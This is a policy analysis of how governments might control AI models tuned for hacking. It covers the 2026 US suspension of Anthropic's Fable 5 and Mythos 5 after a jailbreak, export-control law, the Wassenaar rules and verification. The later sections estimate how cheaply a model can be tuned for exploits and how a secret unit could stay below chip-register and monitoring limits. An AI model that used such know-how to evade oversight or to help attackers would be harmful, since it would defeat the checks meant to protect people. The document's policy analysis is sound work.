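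The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the flaws were minor and already known.

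Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the same exploit demonstration. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, so an attacker could have downloaded it for free and got this help throughout the shutdown. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report can repeat the comparison. Sacks's account contains no such detail. On the public evidence, Anthropic seems right that this jailbreak added little to what attackers already had.

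The government may have worried more about future jailbreaks. Before the launch, Anthropic had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, AISI and private firms. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking help. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick mentioned in his letter the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

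To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score four things:

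- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

A licensing authority could use such a scale to decide when to suspend a model. The first score would fall as open-weight models improved, because jailbreaking a closed model would then give attackers less capability beyond that of the models they could download.

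Without a public standard, the government's motives were open to question. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's contract terms earlier in the year. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

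### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic says it gave them different names because their safeguards differ. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking or some other sensitive subjects, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5. In Anthropic's tests of exploit writing and other offensive work, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress.

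The government was therefore licensing two models with the same abilities. OpenAI trained its GPT-Cyber models further for security work, but Anthropic describes no such training for Mythos 5. A rule on security-tuned models would probably not cover Mythos 5, even though it refuses far less than Fable 5 and Anthropic calls it the best hacking model in the world.

Lutnick avoided this problem by naming the two products. Naming products is quick, but the order left out Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic had released in April. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, and it describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview, or somewhat stronger, in most cases. An agreement based on product names would also need updating with every release, and a developer could argue that it did not cover a slightly modified version under a new name.

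Mythos 5 returned first, although it has fewer safeguards, because the government could approve its users one organisation at a time. Fable 5, the public version, had to wait until officials accepted its safeguards. An international agreement could require user approval for versions with reduced safeguards and a safeguard test for versions open to everyone.

The government kept some influence over Mythos 5 after it lifted the controls. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials on access for more US and foreign partners. It also promised the government early access to new models and their safeguards, along with computing power for government tests. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

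### Whether remote use is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers US export controls on goods and information with both civilian and military uses. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a general rule normally needs.

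Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied the requirement to foreign nationals everywhere, including those from allied countries, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

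Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, because whoever has them has the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's computers when a customer uses the service, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees who work with them.

A model's answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter targeted the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items those answers would help to make.

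Earlier official opinions on access favour Anthropic's customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) decided that providing computing capacity for customers to store data or run programs was not subject to export controls. In 2011 it added that foreign staff could maintain a cloud provider's servers without this counting as an export of the customers' content, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) extended the same reasoning to software that customers use online without downloading it. A Fable 5 customer is in much the same position, sending text to Anthropic's computers and receiving text back without ever getting the program.

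Loveless, who supports the government, argues more broadly in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This explains why a government would want the power to control such models, but the bureau still has to show that remote use releases the technology to the user.

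A customer might transfer some of a model's ability to another model through distillation, which involves sending the first model a very large number of questions and training the second on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review compares the situation to ordinary software. The rule on deemed exports does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program, even though a skilled person can reverse-engineer it. By the same logic, a customer does not receive a model's technology just by chatting with it, even if they could in theory distil it.

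In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau does not currently have the power to control remote use. But legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt, so the bureau's own opinions are better evidence of its current powers.

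Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It asked a judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). The government removed the controls a week later, which gives a court less reason to decide the case. Some members of Congress had also written to Lutnick that the action appeared to be a significant new application of export control powers, with consequences for the wider AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

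An international agreement that restricted only exports would face the same dispute in any country with similar law. Governments could avoid it by passing laws that require a licence for the service itself, wherever the customer is. Such laws could also cover domestic customers, whom export controls do not restrict.

### The earlier control on model weights

The United States had already tried a more conventional control. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added model weights to the export control list as category 4E091. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. The bureau was concerned that foreign governments or criminals might steal weights stored abroad, or that a buyer might pass them on.

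The category covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the bureau chose training compute as a reasonable proxy for performance. The threshold did not depend on a model's hacking skill or its refusals. Because the control applied to weights, it would not have stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 through Anthropic's service.

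Open-weight models were exempt because US export controls do not apply to published technology. Modified versions were also exempt if their makers published them. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a closed model made from an open one was controlled only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.

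Fine-tuning for security work would fall far below this threshold. Yang and colleagues used 256 GPUs to make OpenAegis. If each GPU performed 10^15 operations a second without interruption, the 256 GPUs would need about three years to reach 2.5 × 10^25 operations. A company could have tuned an open model for hacking, kept the result private and exported the weights without a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* was stricter about versions of closed models. Fine-tuning adds to the computation used to train a model, so a version of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would also be above that threshold. For weights produced abroad with equipment under US control, the rule expressly included those that someone had trained further or modified after training. A security-tuned version of a leading closed model would therefore have needed a licence regardless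 of what the tuning had changed.

The control was never tested in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the change as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, says it expects a replacement.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released the two models. The order requires agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. Because the test measures what a model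 can do, it addresses the concern more directly than 4E091's count of operations does.

Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order says these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing, prior clearance or permits for developing, publishing or releasing new models.

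However, developers cannot opt out of the classification. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the NSA can assess a model whether or not its developer takes part, and need not tell the developer the result. Keeping the test classified makes it harder for developers to train models specifically to pass it, but also makes the result hard to challenge. Foreign governments could not rely on such a test in an agreement unless they could see how it worked.

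The order's provision against licensing does not mention export controls, as Wilson Sonsini notes, and a covered model would be a strong candidate for them. Ten days after the order, Lutnick imposed his licence requirement under other laws. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress might consider how that action affects companies' compliance with the voluntary scheme. Companies have a reason to cooperate if the government can shut down a model that it has not examined. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, although Axios reports that the company did not consider such reviews sustainable.

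The order does not address modified versions. Its benchmark applies to AI models in general, so the NSA could test a security-tuned model, but no provision automatically covers a version of a covered model or asks its developer to submit it again. Some companies may submit such versions anyway. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, which, judging by its name, is a security version of a general model. Someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model has little reason to submit it voluntarily.

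The detailed framework might address modified versions, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials said in August that they had finished it on time. The Next Web reported that the framework was unclassified but its benchmarks and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others reviewed a draft on 4 August. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that open-source developers were largely left out, although they would know most about how people modify published models.

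### Closed services and published weights

The June order shows that a government can stop all public use of a closed model within hours, readmit selected users and obtain a change to the safeguards. This was possible because one American company controlled every copy that customers used. But the order was very imprecise. American users lost access under a rule meant for foreigners, and Axios reports that the shutdown weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records the order as a harmful trade measure. Checking customers' identities in advance would let a government restrict fewer people.

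If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the same letter would have achieved very little. The government could have told Anthropic and American hosting sites to stop distributing them, but people around the world would have had three days to copy them. Fable's classifiers are separate systems that run on Anthropic's service, so anyone with the weights could have run the model without them. Apart from any refusals trained into the model itself, publishing Fable 5 would have meant publishing Mythos 5. Anthropic could not have added the new classifier to those copies or replaced their dangerous answers with ones from Opus 4.8.

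The exemption for published technology would also have weakened the legal basis. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any authority to require a licence before publication. American law also gives the Commerce Department little control over Kimi K2.7, which a Chinese company had already published and which found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests.

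## The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

A single government imposed the licence requirement for Fable 5. The closest precedent for an international agreement is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members agreed to control some tools used for hacking.

The Arrangement dates from 1996 and is not a treaty. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that the members meet in Vienna each December to update common lists of controlled items, and that they decide by consensus. Each government writes the lists into its own law and decides on export licences itself, so one country can apply the same entry more strictly than another.

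### What the members agreed in 2013

The term "intrusion software" in the 2013 entries covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protections such as sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated part of the computer. The software must also either extract or alter data, or divert a program from its normal path so that it runs instructions supplied from outside. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools.

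Just Security points out that the agreement does not control intrusion software itself. It controls the products and knowledge around it. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) has four relevant entries:

- 4.A.5: systems and equipment specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software
- 4.D.4: software specially designed or modified for the same purposes
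- 4.D.1.a: software for developing or producing items in the first two entries
- 4.E.1: technology for developing, producing or using those items, and technology for developing intrusion software

In export law, "technology" means the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product.

A company that sells spyware to a foreign police force needs no licence under these entries for the program that ends up on a suspect's phone, which is the intrusion software itself. It does need one for the console officers use to build, send and direct the spyware. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes Made to the Lists 2012-2016* gives two reasons for this choice: every instance of intrusion software is different, and any infected device could become an export violation. For example, a traveller with spyware on her phone might have broken the law by crossing a border.

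### The American draft and the objections to it

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, that would have required a licence to export the controlled items to every country except Canada. The bureau said that the controls covered penetration-testing products, and that "technology" included proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. It planned to refuse most applications for items with zero-day exploits or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence. The bureau could also have asked applicants for source code.

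Under this draft, an American researcher who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence to tell the company privately how an attacker could exploit it.

The bureau received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters said the entries were too broad and described the intended products inaccurately. They also objected to the licensing burden on legitimate business and warned that the control on technology could cripple security research. Access Now, a digital rights group, had judged the 2013 entries narrowly tailored to products whose only purpose is surveillance. That fits the products the drafters had in mind, but the original wording also covered software for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it, which describes many tools defenders use. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019),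 in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, add that the controls implicitly covered vulnerabilities and exploits, which export law had not regulated before.

The United States dropped the draft and renegotiated the entries in 2016 and 2017. In December 2017 the members published three changes. They changed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control", which describes malicious tools more closely. They also exempted software that only provides updates authorised by the system's owner, and technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

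The control defines vulnerability disclosure as identifying or reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed. It defines incident response as exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The American researcher could now explain the exploit to the German company without a licence, but the exemption would not cover explaining it to a foreign friend who was only curious.

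### The rule the United States adopted

The United States put the revised entries into its own law in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. The EU had added the 2013 entries to its list by the end of 2014.

The American rule came with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) describes complex limits for China and nearly 40 other countries. The version in force in August 2026, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, mostly excludes government users in those countries. Private users in China qualify only if they belong to a favoured group, such as banks, insurers and hospitals, or need the item for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Nobody may use the exception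 if they know, or have reason to know, that the item will help someone attack a system without its owner's permission.

In the official text on GovInfo, the bureau estimated that the new intrusion-software entries would affect about 1,060 shipments a year. Of these, 1,010 could use the exception and 50 would need a licence application. The estimates are rough because the bureau derived them from general trade statistics, but they show that the rule was much less restrictive than the earlier draft, which required a licence for almost all destinations.

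Most of this retreat came from rules about who receives a tool and why, and the description of the tool itself changed only modestly. Drafters of a rule on security-tuned models would probably also have to focus on recipients and their purposes, since defenders and attackers want the same models. They would have to work faster, since OpenAI alone released four such models in 2026.

### Applying the entries to a model's weights

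The Wassenaar entries do not mention AI models. If OpenAI wanted to sell a foreign security firm a copy of the weights of GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it trained to develop exploit chains, the most obvious entry to consider would be 4.D.4, on software.

The first difficulty is that model weights may not count as "software". The Arrangement defines software as programs, meaning instructions that a computer can carry out, whereas weights are numbers that a separate program uses. When the United States briefly controlled the weights of advanced models in 2025, it put them in category 4E091, where the E stands for technology. A government could reasonably classify weights as either software or technology, and members that chose differently would apply different entries to the same file.

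"Specially designed or modified" fits this model well, because OpenAI modified it for security work by fine-tuning it. OpenAI's defensive purpose would not necessarily exempt the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) that much penetration-testing software is specially designed to deliver and control intrusion software. But the phrase would exclude GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5, since their developers built them as general-purpose models. It is unclear whether only removing refusals, as in the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview, counts.

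The entry's term "generation" fits a model that writes exploits, as long as the exploits meet the definition of intrusion software. An exploit that defeats a program's protections and then runs the attacker's code meets it, but an input that only crashes the program does not. OpenAegis learned mainly to produce inputs that only cause crashes, so the entry might not cover it.

The phrase "command and control, or delivery" describes an AI agent that breaks into a network and directs malicious code there. Within such an agent, the phrase best fits the software that connects the model to the tools and the target. A company could export that software separately from the model, or the customer could write it.

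If a government instead classified weights as technology, the relevant entry would be the part of 4.E.1 on developing intrusion software. Because this part does not require the technology to be "specially designed", it could cover Astra as well as GPT-5.6-Cyber, if a model's ability to write exploits counts as information for developing them. This reading is strained, because nobody can extract that information from the weights as they could from a manual. This reading would also bring most leading general-purpose models under an entry written for surveillance companies.

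### Hosted access and training data

The entries place almost no limits on hosted access. A foreign customer of OpenAI's Daybreak programme never receives the weights. The bureau's 2022 guidance says that running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States is not an export, even for a client overseas, and that the regulations do not control services. By this reasoning, a foreign customer would not need a licence under these entries to use GPT-5.6-Cyber. The order on Fable 5 applied to foreign users under other legal powers.

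Some of the model's answers could still require a licence. An exploit would not need one, because the bureau treats exploits as intrusion software. But if the model wrote a program for managing hundreds of infected computers, that program could fall under 4.D.4, and sending it abroad could be an export. The operator would have to find such answers among millions of harmless ones.

If a penetration-testing firm sends 2,000 unpublished exploits to a tuning service in another country as training data, with notes explaining how to build each one, it needs no licence for the exploits themselves. The notes, however, are technology for developing intrusion software, and they match the Wassenaar text more clearly than any other part of a security-tuned model. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure would probably not cover them, because the tuning service is not responsible for fixing the flaws.

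The firm could leave out the notes, and the recipient could use a capable model to write new ones, much as GLM 5.2 produced the worked solutions that OpenAegis learned from. Controlling explanations therefore makes less sense than it did when only human experts could write them.

| Item sent privately to another country | Closest entry | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model tuned to write exploits | 4.D.4 or 4.E.1 | Unclear |
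| Access to the model on a US server | None | No licence |
| Exploit code for training | None | No licence |
| Explanations of how to build exploits | 4.E.1 | Controlled, with exceptions |
| Programs written to train the model | 4.D.1.a | Controlled only if the model falls under 4.D.4 |

### The exemption for published software

All of this applies only to private transfers. The Arrangement's general notes exempt software and technology "in the public domain", meaning that they are available without restrictions on sharing them further. American law has the same exemption.

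The exemption would cover most open-weight models, whether or not someone has tuned them for hacking. Kimi K3 would probably qualify, because Moonshot's licence lets people pass on the weights. A version that its maker shares only with vetted customers would not qualify.

A company might need a licence to send a tuned model to one security firm in China, but not to publish the same weights for everyone, including that firm. An export control that exempts publication cannot limit open weights, and it gives developers a reason to publish if they want to avoid applying for a licence.

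The members could exclude the weights of certain models from the public-domain exemption. They have already excluded encryption and other information-security products from a neighbouring exemption for software on general retail sale. The new exclusion would have to be narrow, because security researchers rely on the public-domain exemption to share open-source testing tools. It would also turn an export control into a rule on publication, which many governments have much less legal power to impose.

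### Criminal laws based on intent

Governments have also tried to deal with hacking tools through criminal law. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, in force since 2004, has about 80 parties, including the United States and most of Europe. Article 6, on misuse of devices, requires parties to punish anyone who produces, sells or distributes a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime, intending it to be used that way. Possession with the same intent is also an offence. Parties may opt out of much of the article. It expressly excludes authorised testing and the protection of computer systems.

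Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime is very similar. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. China and Russia, which never joined the Budapest Convention, were among the first to sign. The convention is open for signature until 31 December 2026 and takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. That may take a while, since the UN's convention against corruption needed only 30 ratifications and took two years to get them.

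Neither article has an exemption for published software. Someone who removed an open model's refusals and posted the model on a criminal forum for extortion gangs could be guilty even if anyone could download it for free. The articles could also apply to a private sale within one country, which export controls don't cover. Courts would still have to accept that tuned weights are a program or a device.

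The intent requirement protects OpenAI and the penetration-testing firm, and probably most people who publish uncensored models. It also protects a careless developer whose model later helps thousands of attackers. Prosecutors need evidence of intent, such as advertisements or messages to customers, and they usually get it after the tool is in use. Both conventions require states to assist each other's investigations, though a government can still find grounds to refuse.

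These laws would therefore help against sellers of criminal hacking models, but they would do little to stop a state from building its own hacking models, because government hackers normally act with legal authority at home.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to deal with the commercial market in hacking tools, especially spyware. In Paris in April 2025, a group of mostly Western governments endorsed a code of practice that calls on states to control exports, set rules for their own purchases and use of such tools, and act against companies that enable abuse.

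The process covers services as well as software, so it could extend to hosted access more easily than the Wassenaar entries could. It also addresses governments as customers. For example, a government could refuse to buy security-tuned models from developers that do not vet their other users. OpenAI and its competitors want government contracts, so such a policy might influence them without any new law.

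However, the code is voluntary, so a government that ignores it faces criticism at most. Neither China nor Russia endorsed it. The code also concerns a market in which companies sell expensive products to a fairly small number of buyers, and someone who downloads an open model and tunes it at home is outside that market.

### Members, vetoes and enforcement

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members can restrict what their companies send to China, but the Arrangement does not require China to restrict what Moonshot or Alibaba sends to anyone else. Because China-based companies make many of the best open-weight models, China's absence leaves a far larger gap than it did for the spyware of 2013. China could adopt matching controls without joining, and its draft export rules on AI-generated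 malware suggest some interest in the subject.

Russia's membership causes a different problem, because any member can block a change. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, reports that a Russian veto prevented several additions to the lists, and that a growing number of states and the EU have adopted those controls anyway. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes a September EU update that included commitments member states had accepted beyond the Arrangement's common decisions. Willing governments could control security-tuned weights in the same way. They would reach an agreement faster, but it would not include Russia or China.

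The changes the chair announced for 2025 concerned items such as lasers, cameras and parachutes. The members were due to meet again in December 2026.

The Arrangement has no inspectors. Members share information about transfers and their experience of licensing and enforcement, but each government judges its own companies' compliance. Governments in turn rely largely on exporters to recognise that they need a licence and apply for one. Customs officers can open a crate containing a laser, but they cannot inspect an adapter for Kimi K3.1 Pro sent over an encrypted connection.

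Export controls also apply only when something leaves the country or reaches a foreigner. A government that tunes a model for its own intelligence service exports nothing, so it could comply with the Wassenaar entries while building the kind of model its rivals fear.

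## What verification would need to see

The Wassenaar Arrangement leaves each government to check its own exporters. Governments that agreed to ban or license security-tuned models would probably also want to check each other, since none would want to give up such models while a rival secretly kept them. These checks are called verification.

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with computing power. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford University, explains why. Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and chips. People can copy data and algorithms in secret, but chips are physical objects, and one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones. Training a leading model also takes too many chips to hide easily. Security tuning takes far fewer, so tracking chips is a less reliable way to detect it.

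### The EU's one-third rule

The European Union already considers the amount of computing used when deciding whether modifying a model creates new legal duties. Its AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

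Modifiers often do not know how much computing went into training the original model. In that case, according to Freshfields, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission, which defines a general-purpose model as one that was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, images or video.

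The word "indicative" might allow the rules to cover a small modification with a large effect. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that most fine-tuning stays below the limit.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the limit applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. A developer's own fine-tuned version counts as the same model, so OpenAI would remain responsible for GPT-5.6-Cyber as a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that tuned Alibaba's Qwen for hacking would usually take on none of a provider's duties. The high limit makes sense for the Commission's stated purpose of balancing innovation and regulation, but a rough calculation shows that it would be nearly useless for finding security-tuned models.

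### How little computing tuning needs

The European Commission (2025) offers two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. For the second, engineers often use a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The active parameters are the weights the model uses for each token. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per active weight, and working out how to change the weights takes about four more.

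Suppose a model with 17 billion active parameters, like OpenAegis, is trained on 3 billion tokens. The token count is invented, because Yang and colleagues do not report theirs. They went through their examples three times, so 3 billion tokens would correspond to 1 billion tokens of distinct material, or about 7,600 recorded work sessions at the team's maximum length of 131,072 tokens.

The run would take about 3 × 10^20 operations. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, can in theory perform almost 10^15 operations a second. At a more realistic 4 × 10^14, one GPU would need a little over 200 hours, and 256 GPUs would need about 50 minutes. If a GPU cost $3 an hour to rent, the run would cost about $640.

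This is roughly one-hundredth of the EU's lower fallback figure and one ten-thousandth of the higher one. Basing the limit on the original model's actual training compute would not help much. Tuning uses the same active parameters as the original training, so the one-third rule becomes a ratio of tokens. If Alibaba had trained the original on 3 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to use 1 trillion to reach the limit, over 300 times as many as in the example. Even ten trial runs before the final one would not bring the project close to any of these limits.

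Making the training examples can take longer than the training itself. GLM 5.2, the teacher model for OpenAegis, has 40 billion active parameters, and running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. With its written procedure for analysing flaws, GLM 5.2 solved 46.5% of CyberGym tasks in 15-minute attempts. If it solved the same share of the training tasks, and its failed attempts were as long as its successful ones, it would have to process about 2.2 billion tokens to produce 1 billion tokens of successful examples.

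That comes to about 1.7 × 10^20 operations, a little over half the training total. But chips usually run much less efficiently when generating text than when training a model. At a tenth of the earlier speed, the teacher would need about 1,200 GPU-hours. To an inspector, this would look like ordinary use of a model. A later project could also skip building the tasks and use the ones Yang and colleagues have published.

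### Following a secret project

Suppose a state's cyber unit secretly uses its own computers to tune Qwen 3.5 for hacking. Each stage would leave some evidence, but outsiders would have trouble seeing most of it.

| Stage | Evidence | Who might see it | Innocent activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the weights | Download of several hundred gigabytes | Hosting site, network operator | Any organisation adopting the model |
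| Preparing the data | Collections of flaws, automatic checks, long sessions with a teacher model | Staff, operator of a hosted teacher model | Research on finding and fixing bugs |
| Training | A few hundred GPU-hours | Staff, data-centre operator | Tuning a model for customer service |
| Testing | Exploits, copies of real networks | Staff, equipment suppliers | Training for penetration testers |
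| Use | Network traffic, malicious code | Victims, security firms, intelligence agencies | Authorised penetration tests |

The download is the weakest evidence, because the unit may already use Qwen for translation or programming, or it may copy the file from another agency's disk, leaving the hosting site with no record. To tune a closed model, the unit would have to get the developer's cooperation or steal the weights.

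The training data would be the best evidence of the project's purpose, though a defensive team might have the same data. If the unit used a closed model as its teacher, that model's operator might notice the requests, but the unit could avoid that risk by running GLM 5.2 on its own machines.

Most verification proposals concentrate on the training stage, which is the least distinctive stage of this project. The 256 GPUs would draw perhaps a quarter of a megawatt for under an hour. Harack and colleagues note that satellite images can show the rough size of a data centre but not the computations inside it. Even an inspector in the building, watching the chips, would need to see the data to know that the unit was not tuning a model for customer service. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges this general difficulty of telling benign AI work from dangerous work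 in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

Testing could reveal more, because the unit needs something to attack. It might buy the industrial controllers that a rival's power stations use and build a copy of the stations' network. A foreign intelligence agency that learned of the purchases could guess at the plan, but security firms buy the same equipment to work out how to protect it.

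Several signs together would be more convincing than any one of them. An agency would have reason to be suspicious if it saw a known hacking unit hire machine-learning engineers, collect exploits and build a replica of a power station. It would still have to rule out that the unit was using an unmodified model, which an agreement limited to tuned models would allow.

### Chip registers and the MIRI draft treaty

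The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that relies heavily on tracking chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, gives the same main limits:

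- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- Any training run above 10^22 operations needs approval and monitoring.

To approve a run, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written permission at the training site. The government concerned would have to show officials all the code and data. These strong powers would not apply to the worked example, which uses 3 × 10^20 operations. That is about 1/330 of the threshold for the ban on further training and 1/33 of the level at which monitoring begins. The draft expressly allows runs of that size without oversight.

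The draft also restricts where people can keep chips. Any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in computing capacity or in memory (1,280 gigabytes) would have to be in a declared facility. Each government would register the chips' location, type and serial numbers and update the register every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

If the 256 GPUs used for OpenAegis were equivalent to H100s, they would be 16 times this limit, and the team would have had to work in a declared facility. Inspectors there might detect the training run, but it would be legal, and nobody would have to show them the data.

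A secret unit might prefer to stay below the chip limit. Sixteen H100s could do the example's training in about 13 hours, but they might not have enough memory. Yang and colleagues retrained all 397 billion weights, which in a common setup takes about 16 bytes per weight, or over 6,000 gigabytes in total. An undeclared cluster could have only a fifth of that. But training only an adapter needs far less memory. Stored at one byte each, the weights would take up about 400 gigabytes, leaving room for the rest of the work. The unit could also choose a smaller model, such as the 35-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues tuned.

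If governments lowered the monitoring limit below 3 × 10^20 operations, they would have to monitor a great deal of ordinary fine-tuning, some of it done on a single GPU over nine days. A reader commenting on MIRI's explanation of its limits makes the same objection to policing runs of 10^20 operations, which an H100 at full speed could finish in 27 hours. The limit might also have to keep falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability drops by a factor of three each year.

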